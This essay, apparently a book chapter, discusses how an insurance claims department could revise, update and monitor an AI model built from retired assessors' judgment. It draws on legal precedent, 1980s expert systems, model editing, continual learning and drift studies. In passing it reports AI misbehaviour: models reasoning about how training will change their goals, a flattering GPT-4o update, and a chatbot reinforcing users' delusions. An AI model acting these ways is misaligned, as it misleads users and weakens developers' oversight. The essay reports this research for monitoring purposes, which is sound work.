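The claims department could let any assessor depart from a rule on a single claim, provided they write down which fact makes the claim different, much as a court does when it distinguishes a precedent. When three assessors have made the same exception, the department could consider adding it to the model. Changing the rule for everybody should require more authority, and the evidence required should depend on what is wrong with the rule.

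| Reason for the change | What the proposer has to show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The file misstates what the experts did | Old claims that the experts decided differently | One assessor, with a colleague to check |
| The rule rests on a false belief | Outcomes, such as how quickly late claimants recovered | A panel of three |
| The rule is biased against a group | A comparison across many claims | A panel of three, including someone from outside the department |
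| The standard is out of date | A change in the law, court awards or company policy, or a written argument that the old standard is unfair | The head of claims, on the panel's advice |

These suggestions are adapted from legal practice, and no organization appears to have tested them on captured judgment. British courts require more than a difference of opinion to overrule a precedent. That standard is most useful for the last row, because no measurement can settle what a neck injury is worth, but it would be too strict for the other rows. Courts defer to precedents partly because two sides argued the case and a judge published the reasons. Ruth's two-week rule came from an interview and nobody argued against it, so the department should need much less evidence to drop it.

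Hathaway proposes that courts relax the doctrine of precedent where following past decisions is especially harmful. Suppose one rule underpays 600 claimants by $500 each per year, a total of $300,000, and another underpays two claimants by $500 each, a total of $1,000. The department could suspend the first rule as soon as there is reasonable evidence against it and leave the second for a routine review.

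The Supreme Court's procedure is also worth copying. A party that wants the court to overrule one of its own decisions must say so when it asks for permission to appeal. The court then sits with at least seven judges instead of the usual five, so that nobody can object that one group of five has outvoted another. The claims department could announce any proposal to overrule a rule and include on the panel at least one assessor whom Ruth did not train.

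Burrows gives an example of overruling without notice. In 2018 the Supreme Court overruled an 11-year-old decision about interest on wrongly paid tax, which saved the government £4 billion to £5 billion. Neither side had asked it to, only five judges sat, and the judgment did not mention the court's power to overrule. Burrows, who had appeared for the tax authority in the case, thinks courts should avoid silent overruling because it leaves readers unsure which decisions still stand. A captured rule is even easier to change silently, since COLLEAGUE.SKILL handles a corrected typo and an abolished standard in the same way.

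### Storing reasons with the rule

Burrows separates the rule that explains a result from the further reasoning behind that rule. A court can reject the reasoning and keep the rule if there is a better argument for it. The claims department should store the two separately so that it can do the same. If medical records disprove the belief behind the two-week rule, somebody might still defend the rule as a check on fraud. The panel should then record the new reason and ask for evidence for it, instead of keeping the rule on an argument that nobody has examined.

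Each rule's entry might contain the reason, the evidence, the date, any expert who disagreed, and the facts that would make the rule obsolete. A long wait for appointments would be one such fact for the two-week rule. The experts may not know their real reasons and may invent plausible ones afterwards, so the department should mark which reasons it has checked.

The record should also list which older rules a new one replaces. A model that has both in its files may not recognize that one replaces the other. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers give a language model the text of a court decision and ask which earlier case the decision overruled. The claims department could test its own model by giving it a new rule and asking which of the other 199 no longer apply.

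### When a rule should lapse

All these procedures begin when somebody objects to a rule. An expiry date brings a rule up for review even if nobody has complained. Legislatures do this with sunset clauses, under which a law lapses on a set date unless they renew it. Crootof reports that the legal scholar Eugene Volokh has proposed replacing AI judges every three years to keep up with changing attitudes to legal values. Replacement would achieve little if the new model were trained on decisions that people had made on the old one's advice.

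Renewing a rule that is due to expire can become routine. The USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, set an expiry date for 16 surveillance provisions. In 2006 the US Congress made 14 of them permanent. One of the other two, which the government relied on to collect telephone records in bulk, came up for renewal several times before Congress restricted it in 2015, two years after a leak revealed the collection. One law is not enough to judge how often expiry dates work, but here the expiry date led to substantial change only after the leak gave critics evidence.

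The claims department could give each rule a five-year term and stagger the dates, so that 40 of the 200 expired each year. If each review took half a day, the panel would need 20 working days a year. In the earlier example, human successors dropped 3 per cent of their remaining rules a year, or about 14 per cent over five years. To match that rate, the panel would have to replace five or six of the 40 rules it reviewed each year.

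Reviewers may renew most rules because the rules are good, so a high renewal rate doesn't prove that they are careless. The department can check whether they are reviewing carefully by having them value a sample of past claims before they see what the rule recommends. If they arrive at about $4,000, they have a reason to renew the limit. If they arrive at $6,000 but renew it anyway, they should have to explain why.

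The department also has to decide what happens if the panel misses a deadline. If the old rule continues, a busy panel can preserve it by doing nothing. If the rule lapses, assessors have to value those claims without a recommendation. This gives managers a reason to hold the review on time, but may produce unequal offers in the meantime. Lapsing makes sense for a rule that affects many people and rests on weak evidence. A safety rule, such as the gas engineers' instruction to leave the house after a suspected leak, should stay in force until somebody replaces it.

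Five years will not suit every rule. A belief about which garages overcharge might need checking every year, and a safety rule much less often. A court ruling or a new clinic should prompt an immediate review of the relevant rules.

Some rules would need less review if they referred to a standard that other people keep current. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that legislatures and courts routinely update the law that a law-following AI system is designed to follow, although developers still have to give the system the changes and revise their tests. The claims department could replace "offer at most $4,000" with an instruction to offer what local courts currently award for minor neck injuries, and supply the latest awards. The amount would then change with the awards, but assessors would still have to decide which injuries count as minor.

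## Updating the model after its experts have left

If a panel votes to drop a rule, somebody still has to change the model, and the people who understood the rule best may have left. Companies had this problem in the 1980s with expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. These programs provide the longest record of what happens to experts' judgment after it is first built into a program.

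### Programs built on one specialist

The Campbell Soup Company built an expert system in 1985, when Aldo Cimino was about to retire after 44 years there. According to Oravec's *Canning Knowledge*, the company reportedly meant the program to replace him and did not train apprentices. Oravec writes that the program judged cooking times, but the Computer Museum's *Expert Systems*, an exhibition text from the period, says it diagnosed faults in the cookers that sterilize canned food. One rule in the exhibition is that when the temperature at a cooker's cooling spray is wrong, the valve is faulty if it has not opened despite correct air signals at the controller.

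Such a rule stays true as long as the cookers stay the same, so Cimino's successors would have had little reason to revise it. The lack of apprentices would matter more once the factory bought new cookers, because nobody would know the old ones well enough to tell which rules still applied.

In 1983, General Electric's program for repairing diesel locomotives had about 530 rules, which represented part of one senior field engineer's knowledge, according to Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*. The company delivered a version for field testing that July and planned to expand it to about 1,200 rules. The first 530 were less than half of what the company thought the program needed, so someone had to be available to supply the rest.

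### XCON at Digital Equipment

XCON, a program used by the computer maker Digital Equipment, dealt with a subject that changed all the time. It checked customers' orders, added missing parts and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it with help from the company's technical editors, who had been doing this work by hand. They delivered it in 1980 with about 750 rules.

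Polit, an insider, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that most of the engineers who took over XCON were not AI specialists and that none of them knew its programming language. They needed about a year and much help from the university before they could maintain it themselves. When a second program arrived, the XCON group had no time for it, so Digital had to train more people. It eventually set up fourteen weeks of classes followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

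By 1986, Digital's XCON had about 3,500 rules. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, estimate that the work since the prototype took more than 50 person-years, an average of about eight people for six years. Slightly under 40 per cent of the added rules made major refinements to what the program knew, and 10 per cent made minor ones. About 35 per cent covered new types of computer, and 15 per cent new tasks such as laying out cables. Nearly half of the additions therefore corrected or completed the knowledge originally captured, and Digital still employed technical editors while it made them. A department whose assessors have all retired would have to find such corrections without their help.

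A group at Digital also sorted each reported problem by cause, such as a wrong description of a part, a wrong rule, a missing rule or a mistake in the order itself. A named person was responsible for each cause and had to get the right information and change the system.

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* that XCON had 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 12 per working day. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change, and Digital was writing a replacement in a new language designed for easier upkeep.

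Half the rules in a year is far more than the 3 per cent that human successors dropped in the claims department's starting example. But the editors would also have had to learn about each new product, so XCON's revision gap was probably small. Its users also could not overlook an outdated rule for long, because a computer ordered with the wrong parts did not work.

In *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) describe a similar program for telephone equipment at AT&T. They report that Digital's product knowledge had become too complex for one person to maintain, so Digital divided XCON's rules into modules for different specialists. AT&T kept its product knowledge in one place, in a language that automatically detected many contradictions, and product experts checked the rules with the programmers.

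Some of AT&T's rules followed from the physical structure of the equipment. Others came from the marketing department, or existed to make ordering simpler or manufacturing cheaper. A new engineer could work out from the equipment that two parts do not fit together, but would have to ask somebody why marketing had ruled out a combination that does fit.

### Why most expert systems lapsed

Gill used a telephone survey to trace commercial expert systems from a catalogue compiled in 1987. Most had fallen into disuse by 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. The main reasons for disuse seemed to be that users did not accept the system, its developers left, the handover to maintenance staff went badly or the company's priorities changed. Poor technical or economic results did not explain why many of the systems were short-lived.

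One program that lasted diagnosed faults in power-plant generators at Westinghouse. It started with seven generators in 1985, and after several rewrites a later version monitored more than 1,200 gas turbines.

Abandoning a model takes its judgments out of use. If the claims department stopped using its model after five years, while younger assessors still followed 170 of the 200 rules, the revision gap would be 0 − 0.85 = −0.85. The record of the 1980s therefore gives little support to the fear that captured judgment becomes entrenched, since organizations more often let it disappear.

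Language models may stay in use longer without maintenance. XCON would have failed visibly when a new computer went on sale, but a language model with an outdated rule about neck injuries still produces fluent, plausible recommendations and costs little to keep running.

### Changing the instructions or the stored cases

A modern system is easiest to update without changing the model's weights. To raise the neck limit from $4,000 to $6,000 in a skill file, a maintainer changes the figure and the reason given for it, removes any contradictory passages, and runs some old claims through the model to check that its offers have changed. This test is especially important if the department has also fine-tuned the model on old claims, because the model may still apply the $4,000 limit in cases that the new wording doesn't clearly cover.

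Retrieved cases need more work because old ones usually outnumber new ones. Suppose the department has 300 neck claims settled under the old limit and adds 20 settled under the new one. The system looks up five cases for each new claim. If all 320 are equally good matches, about 72 per cent of searches will return no cases settled under the new limit. The department should remove the old cases from the index, or add a note to each one that the limit has changed, and keep the originals elsewhere as a record.

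### Editing one fact in the weights

Knowledge editing changes a single fact inside a model without a new round of training. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Meng and colleagues treated part of a language model as a lookup table. The subject of a sentence, such as the Eiffel Tower, produces a list of numbers called a key, k. A grid of weights, W, turns the key into another list, called a value, which leads the model to answer that the tower is in Paris. To make the model answer "Rome" instead, an editor finds a value v that produces this answer and changes the weights to

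W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ,

where u is a list of numbers with uᵀk = 1. For the key k, the new weights give Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as intended. The editor also chooses u to have little effect on other keys, so that most other facts stay nearly the same.

This method suits a fact with one subject and one answer. The assessors' belief that a late visit to the doctor means a slight injury isn't about any one subject, and it could affect thousands of offers without ever being stated.

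Editing one fact can also leave related facts unchanged. If an edit changes whom a model names as a country's prime minister, its answer about the prime minister's spouse should change too. In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), Roi Cohen and colleagues tested about 5,000 edits for such related changes. Leading editing methods often failed to make them, and supplying the new fact in the model's instructions worked better. A department that can state its new rule in words should therefore probably put it in the model's instructions before trying to edit any weights.

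### Training on new examples without losing old ones

Fine-tuning can change a judgment that nobody can put into words, but it may damage other judgments through catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers, then to add two, and it lost most of what it had learned about adding one.

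Forgetting happens because the same weights contribute to many answers. Suppose a simple claims model calculates offers for both neck and back injuries by multiplying the expected weeks of pain by a single weight, $1,000. The department then trains it only on new neck claims settled at $1,500 a week. The weight rises to $1,500, which also raises every back offer by half.

The usual protection is replay, in which engineers mix a sample of old examples with the new ones, then train and test the model on both. With captured judgment, the old examples also contain the standard that the department wants to drop. If 100 neck claims at $6,000 are mixed with 300 similar ones at $4,000, and nothing in the inputs distinguishes the two groups, the estimate that minimizes squared error is their average, $4,500. The department has to remove or revalue the old neck claims before it replays the rest.

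Years of retraining can also reduce a network's plasticity, its ability to learn new things. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling two kinds of picture apart. In an earlier version of the work, accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a much simpler model. Resetting a small share of the least-used units during training preserved plasticity. A claims model updated once a year would face far fewer task changes, so forgetting is probably the more urgent problem for the department.

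Continual learning means training a model on new material without losing what it already does well. Several approaches from 2025 reduced forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared fine-tuning on supplied answers with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. At similar performance on a new task, reinforcement learning caused less forgetting. Forgetting depended on how far the model's answers to the new task moved from the original model's, and reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the original.

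In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only those that the new facts activated much more than ordinary text did. After the model learned the new facts, its score on an older set of questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 71 per cent using an adapter and 89 per cent using ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model. *Nested Learning* (2025), from Google researchers, proposes models whose parts update at different rates, so that some can adapt quickly while others retain older knowledge.

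These methods make an update safer, but they may also make captured judgment last longer. In a test of forgetting, any change in old answers counts as damage, which makes sense for arithmetic or grammar. But training that preserves everything outside the new examples will also preserve any of the retired assessors' mistakes that those examples don't contradict.

Separate adapters can limit how far a change spreads. A common type leaves a grid of weights fixed and adds to it the product of two much thinner grids. Only the thinner grids change in training. A grid with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns contains 16 million weights, while an adapter made from grids of 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000 contains 64,000, or 0.4 per cent as many. The claims department could have one adapter for injuries and another for vehicle damage, and retrain the injury adapter without affecting repair estimates. It would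 need a reliable way to send each part of a claim to the right adapter.

Full retraining starts again from a general model and a corrected set of examples. This avoids years of accumulated patches, but someone has to correct the examples. If the department retrained on the same thirty years of claims, the new model would learn the same judgments as the previous one.

Training may not always change a model as its developers intend. In 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that some models occasionally reason about how training will alter their goals, which is another reason to test a model's behavior after an update.

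### Where the new examples come from

Outcomes are the best source for correcting a factual error. Suppose the claims model makes an offer by multiplying two numbers:

offer = p × w,

where w is the number of weeks it expects an injury to last and p is the payment for each week. For people who saw a doctor late, the model expects four weeks and pays $1,000 for each, so it offers $4,000. Follow-up records then show that these people actually take six weeks to recover. Training on the records raises w to six and the offer to $6,000.

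The records cannot correct p in the same way, because the department has no measurement of fair compensation to compare it with.

The department could train the model on a different outcome, such as whether claimants accept an offer without hiring a lawyer. That would change p, but only to reflect what claimants will accept, and people who urgently need money may accept very little. The department would adopt a new norm by choosing what to measure, perhaps without anyone noticing the decision. Outcomes can still give people reasons to change a norm. If records showed that claimants often fell into debt while they recovered, the head of claims might decide to pay more.

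New experts can revise both numbers, but one expert may not know enough to do so alone. Bobrow and colleagues describe a project at Xerox to capture how engineers designed the paper-handling parts of copiers. Some engineers produced plausible designs but could not analyse whether those designs met the requirements, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. The claims department may likewise have one assessor who values injuries well and another who is better at finding faults in valuations. It should collect examples from both, and both should value these claims before they see the model's recommendations, as in the panel's reviews.

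Users' reactions are plentiful, but training on them can reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made it too flattering. The company thought training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to this. In a claims department, claimants would tend to favour high offers, and a manager with a budget to meet might favour low ones. An assessor's approval is also weak evidence that an offer is right if the assessor has two minutes for each claim.

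The model's own output is the easiest training data to use by accident. Suppose the claims department retrains each year on its latest 1,000 settlements, and assessors changed the model's recommendation in only 50 of them. The other 950 examples repeat what the model already does. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models first lose the rare cases. Here, those cases might include the exception for people who live far from a clinic.

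Training a model on its own answers is safer when they can be checked against independent evidence, such as an invoice for estimated repair costs. For other claims, the department should record whether each figure came from a person or the model, and train mainly on figures that assessors reached without the model.

### Testing whether related judgments change

An update may change one answer and leave related answers inconsistent with it. Suppose the panel decides that the department has been paying too little for pain and raises the limit for neck injuries by half. The limit for back injuries should rise too, because the assessors valued them at one and a half times neck injuries. Before the update, the department writes down what it expects to change and what should stay the same. The results below are invented.

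| Test case | Before the update | What the panel intended | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer for a minor neck injury | $4,000 | $6,000 | $6,000 |
| Offer for a comparable back injury | $6,000 | $9,000 | $6,000 |
| Is $4,000 a fair offer for the neck injury? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Estimate for repairing a dented door | $800 | $800 | $800 |

The update changed only one of the three related judgments. The model now values the back injury no higher than the neck injury, and it still describes the old neck offer as fair. A maintainer who tested only neck offers would have reported that the update worked.

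The department could try a broader instruction, such as "increase all payments for pain by half", or add training examples that cover several kinds of injury. It should then repeat the test with differently worded questions. The panel has to decide how far the new standard extends, because there may be a good reason to leave payments for back injuries unchanged. Giving current assessors the same cases, after telling them only about the limit for neck injuries, would also help, because people can be inconsistent too.

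### Approving updates in advance

A careful approval process can delay an update for months. Medical device manufacturers face this problem in the United States, where a significant change to an authorized device normally requires a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In December 2022 Congress gave the agency explicit power to approve predetermined change control plans. Once the FDA has authorized a plan with the device, the manufacturer can make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

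The FDA's guidance for AI software, finalized in December 2024, divides a plan for modifying the software into three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data and retrain, test and release the software, and what results would count as a pass. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together, and how the maker will control the risks. The changes must keep the device within its intended use.

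Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of skin cancer in photographs. Its plan might let it release versions retrained on pictures from new cameras, provided that each new version detects at least as many cancers as the old one in a separate set of test images and raises no more false alarms. The company would need a new application to use the software to diagnose a different disease.

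The claims department could adopt a similar plan with its panel's approval. The plan might allow yearly retraining of the recovery-time estimates and let a maintainer release any version that lowers the average error, does not raise the error for rural claimants, and keeps repair estimates within 2 per cent of their previous values. A change in the payment for a week of pain would fall outside the plan and go to the head of claims.

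Advance approval makes updates quicker but does not oblige anyone to make them, so the department would also need a review date and somebody responsible for the work. It must also choose a pass mark that does not block correct updates. Suppose the plan requires a new version to agree with the retired assessors on 95 per cent of old claims, and the panel has just replaced rules that decide 10 per cent of those claims. A model that applied every new rule correctly would agree with the assessors on at most about 90 per cent, so it could not be released. The department should test factual predictions against recent outcomes, and payments against the panel's current standards.

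## Monitoring drift in the model and in the world

The claims department could carefully approve every update and still find, two years later, that its model makes decisions nobody intended. Drift is a mismatch that grows because the model's behaviour has changed or because the world or its standards have. An unchanged model may apply old figures to new circumstances. The supplier may replace the underlying language model, so that the same skill file leads to different offers. An agent's notes about its work may also change its later decisions.

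These causes need different remedies, but an assessor who notices only that the offers seem wrong cannot tell them apart. Any of them can end the use of the retired assessors' judgment, even if nobody has found a reason to revise it.

### An unchanged model in a changing world

Inflation can change a norm while the file that contains it stays the same. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, then ten years after the assessors retired, the $4,000 limit on minor neck injuries will be worth about $2,980 in the prices of the year they left, an amount they never thought was fair. A count of unchanged rules would still include this limit, although the model would by then be applying a harsher standard than its experts held.

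Factual predictions go out of date too. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied AI "aging", their term for the decline in a model's quality as time passes since it was last trained. They tested four standard kinds of machine-learning model on data from healthcare operations, transport, finance and weather, and described the main patterns of decline. Their models learned from data rather than from experts' decisions, but a rule copied from an expert also depends on the conditions when it was copied.

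A hospital model shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has aged. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, built a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Version 1 had fixed weights, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on about 27,700 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. It missed two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis.

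Its AUC there was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a patient who has the condition higher than one who does not, so random guessing would get 0.5. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 across several outside tests of version 1. These results do not establish that the model had become less accurate, because it may never have worked well at some hospitals. An organization can recognize a decline only if it measured the model's accuracy on its own cases at the start.

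Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which trains on local data, in November 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four American health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, but also large differences between institutions and many false alarms. The paper advises hospitals to run their own tests.

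### Changes made by the supplier

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50 to 76 per cent. In a survey of 1,506 opinion questions, GPT-4 answered 98 per cent in March and 22 per cent in June. GPT-3.5 kept answering almost all of them, but 27 per cent of its answers changed. When the researchers ran the same version of GPT-3.5 twice, only 2.8 per cent (March) or 7.0 per cent (June) of its answers differed, so randomness explains little of the change.

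Average accuracy understated how much the model had changed. GPT-4's accuracy on questions from the American medical licensing exam fell by about 4 percentage points, but 12 per cent of its answers changed. The June version had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

The first version of the paper tested the models only on prime numbers. In a reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that its behaviour had changed but that nothing in the paper showed a loss of capability. In their account, capabilities come from a long and expensive first stage of training, while the cheaper fine-tuning that suppliers regularly repeat strongly affects behaviour. The figures of 84 and 51 per cent come from a revised version of the paper that includes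 composite numbers. Some of these are easy, such as even numbers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor removed numbers with small factors, which may be why they saw no real skill in either version of GPT-4.

Narayanan and Kapoor rightly separate a model's behaviour from its capability, and they acknowledge that a change in behaviour can break a product that relied on the old behaviour. Captured judgment consists of behaviour, so a claims department gains nothing from a model that is still capable of valuing injuries as Ruth did if it no longer does so when given her skill file.

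A dated version of a model is supposed to stay the same, but its judgments may still change. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had language models decide how much to invest in an invented start-up, keeping the pitch the same and varying the founder's name and university. In September 2025, a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave founders with French names 0.30 standard deviations more money than those with White American names. A year later that difference was zero, and the model's preference for graduates of elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37. The overall pattern changed more than chance would explain, but no single change passed the strictest test, and Facchini could not tell whether OpenAI had changed the model or only the way it ran.

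*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports a much larger reversal in ChatGPT-5, which researchers tested with 14 conversation openings. In mid-August 2025, harmful behaviours such as reinforcing a delusion were about ten times as common as helpful ones such as pushing back. In early October, under the same model name, the helpful ones were far more common. GPT-4o changed little over the same period. The sample was small and another AI model did the grading, but a shift this large would matter to anyone who had approved the model in August.

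When a supplier replaces a model openly, the successor can differ just as much. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, tested small models from three successive generations of four open model families on truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores moved by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2 expected from chance, and nearly half of the changes were for the worse. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found that adding "right?" to a statement tended to make older models agree with it and newer ones resist it. An assessor who habitually asks "This one's minor, right?" could therefore get different advice after an upgrade, even though the assessor and the skill file haven't changed.

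Customers often adapt late when a provider withdraws a model. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, examined 3,933 changes to open-source programs that had used a withdrawn OpenAI, Anthropic or Google model. An estimated 82 per cent of the real migrations came after the shutdown date, and only 11 per cent of the changes added a line of code to check results. Some failures produced no error message, as when a program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

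To switch to a replacement model, programs that only sent instructions typically needed six new lines of code, while the 62 that used fine-tuning needed a median of 693 because the tuning did not carry over. An organization can therefore easily lose fine-tuned judgment even though it is hard to revise, at least when the supplier controls the model. An organization that runs its own copy of an openly available model can keep it indefinitely. Some hosting companies also make changes easier to detect. *Silent Updates* (2026) describes how one of them, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can confirm that it is using the version it tested.

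### An agent's accumulating memory

An agent that stores notes between tasks, such as users' preferences or summaries of earlier cases, may apply them where they do not belong. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on tasks to which the preferences stored in their memories, such as a wish to save money, were irrelevant. The agents chose worse tool settings in 38 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with 5 to 12 per cent with neutral memories. The researchers refined the 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so everyday rates are probably lower. In the claims department, a note that a manager likes cheap office supplies might lead the agent to book a cheaper and less thorough medical examination.

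Notes can also lose their meaning as an agent summarizes them repeatedly, which *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) calls semantic drift. For example, "accept a delay of up to six weeks if the claimant lives far from a clinic" might become "be flexible about rural delays" and later "be flexible about delays". Each summary seems reasonable, but the last one also applies to claimants who live near a clinic.

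*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes that an agent's earlier outputs can act as precedents for later ones, so that a small error grows. Unlike a court's precedent, an earlier output may include no reasons and may never have been reviewed.

An agent may also keep applying a judgment stored in its memory after somebody has revised it. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) documents agents that act on an outdated fact or rule even though the update is in their context. If the panel raises the neck limit to $6,000 but an old note still mentions $4,000, the agent may keep offering $4,000. The department should therefore search the agent's notes, as well as its skill file, whenever a rule changes.

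### Why a small revision gap can mislead

Suppose the supplier replaces the base model once a year, and each replacement disrupts 3 per cent of the original rules that the model still follows. After ten years the model would follow about 74 per cent of them, the same share as the human successors follow in the starting example. The revision gap would therefore be zero, and the model would seem to have kept pace with the staff. But nobody would have decided to drop any of the 53 lost rules, and the successors might have dropped a different 53.

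When a human successor stops applying a rule, colleagues can at least ask why. A department that measures the gap should record whether somebody decided to end each rule that is no longer applied. If nobody did, the panel can still choose whether to restore it.

Drift also does not reliably remove bias. In Facchini's tests, every model favoured graduates of elite universities in all 16 runs, although the size and form of the preference changed. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave those it funded about €30,000 more. Its successor funded elite founders 33 points more often but gave those it funded only about €9,000 more. Facchini suggests that models share this preference because they learn from similar data. If so, a bias that the retired assessors shared with most written records might survive many replacements, while an unusual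 local rule, such as the exception for rural claimants, would not be reinforced by that data. Nobody seems to have tested this with captured judgment.

### Building a probe set

A probe set is a fixed collection of test cases given at intervals to the model and to current experts. The first audit for copied bias provides a baseline. For later rounds, the claims department should draw closed claims at random and remove the model's recommendation, the retired assessors' valuation and the amount paid before current assessors value each claim, because an assessor who sees $4,000 may choose a figure close to it.

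The department also has to define disagreement, perhaps as a difference of more than 20 per cent between the two offers. Some disagreement between people is normal, so if two assessors disagree on 4 per cent of claims, a model that disagrees with them on 5 per cent is doing about as well as a colleague would.

Each probe should ask for a sum of money and a reason, because a yes-or-no question, such as whether $4,000 is fair, can give misleading results. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked ten models about moral dilemmas and found that the word "yes", the order of the options and the choice between approving and rejecting could each influence the answer. A new base model might therefore seem to apply a different standard when it differs only in how readily it answers "yes".

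The model should run the probes with the same settings it uses for real claims. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model on medical advice, three-quarters of it subtly harmful, and then tested how often it turned down chances to gain resources or influence it did not need. With step-by-step reasoning on, it turned them down about as often as a model trained on good advice, but with reasoning off, it did so 30 percentage points less often. A department that tested with reasoning on and then switched it off to save money could miss such a change.

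Kaplan also recommends running an unchanged model twice to learn how much its answers vary by chance. In Kaplan's tests, the two runs typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The same idea works for a single claim. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) adapts a method that clinical psychologists use to decide whether a patient has really changed. If the model's offers on one neck claim have a standard deviation of $100, two offers from an unchanged model would differ by more than about $277 only one time in 20. A move from $4,000 to $5,500 would almost certainly be a real change, even if the average over all cases stayed the same.

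### How many cases to test

Suppose the model disagrees with current assessors on 5 per cent of claims, and the department wants to know if this rises to 10 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a change when there is none (the 5 per cent level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise of this size (80 per cent power). If each round uses a new random sample, the number of claims needed per round is

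n = (1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. This gives (0.730 + 0.312)² / 0.0025, or about 435 claims. At ten minutes a claim, each round would take assessors about 73 hours.

The claims have to be independent. Six rewordings of each of 73 claims would make 438 test cases but would provide much less information than 438 different claims, because the model tends to treat rewordings alike. Kaplan therefore counts each original question once, however many versions it has.

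Reusing the same claims can make the test cheaper, because the comparison then depends only on claims whose result changed. Let d be the share that changed in either direction and δ the net rise in disagreement. The formula becomes

n = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ².

If 6 per cent of claims move from agreement to disagreement and 1 per cent move the other way, d is 0.07, δ is 0.05 and about 218 claims are enough. But if results in the two rounds are unrelated, 9.5 per cent would move one way and 4.5 per cent the other, and the department would need about 437. The smaller sample therefore depends on the same claims tending to cause disagreement in both rounds.

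Reused claims have other weaknesses. Assessors may remember their earlier answers, and maintainers may adjust the model until it does well on those particular claims. A set from 2026 would also contain no injuries from a kind of vehicle that first appeared in 2029. The department could keep about 220 claims as a fixed set and value a fresh sample of 435 every year or two. After a supplier changes the model, the department can immediately run the new version on the fixed set and compare its answers with the old model's, without using any of the assessors' time.

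### Separating facts from norms

Two assessors can reach the same figure for different reasons. The claims model's $4,000 offer assumes four weeks of pain at $1,000 a week. One assessor expects six weeks of pain at the same rate, while another expects four weeks but thinks each week deserves $1,500. Both offer $6,000, but the first disagrees with the model about a fact and the second about a norm.

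The department should record both the expected recovery time and the weekly payment for every probe. It should track disagreements about each separately, because recovery records can settle only the factual question of how long recovery takes. If the department compared only final offers, a longer expected recovery could offset a lower weekly payment, and the model's offer could match the assessors' even though both numbers differed.

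Comparing each side's new answers with its own earlier ones helps to find the cause.

| Model's answers to the fixed set | Experts' answers to the fixed set | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changed | Facts or standards have moved | Whether experts changed their estimate of recovery or their payment per week |
| Changed | Unchanged | A new base model, stored notes or a fault in retrieval | Whether the change disappears when the agent's memory is empty |
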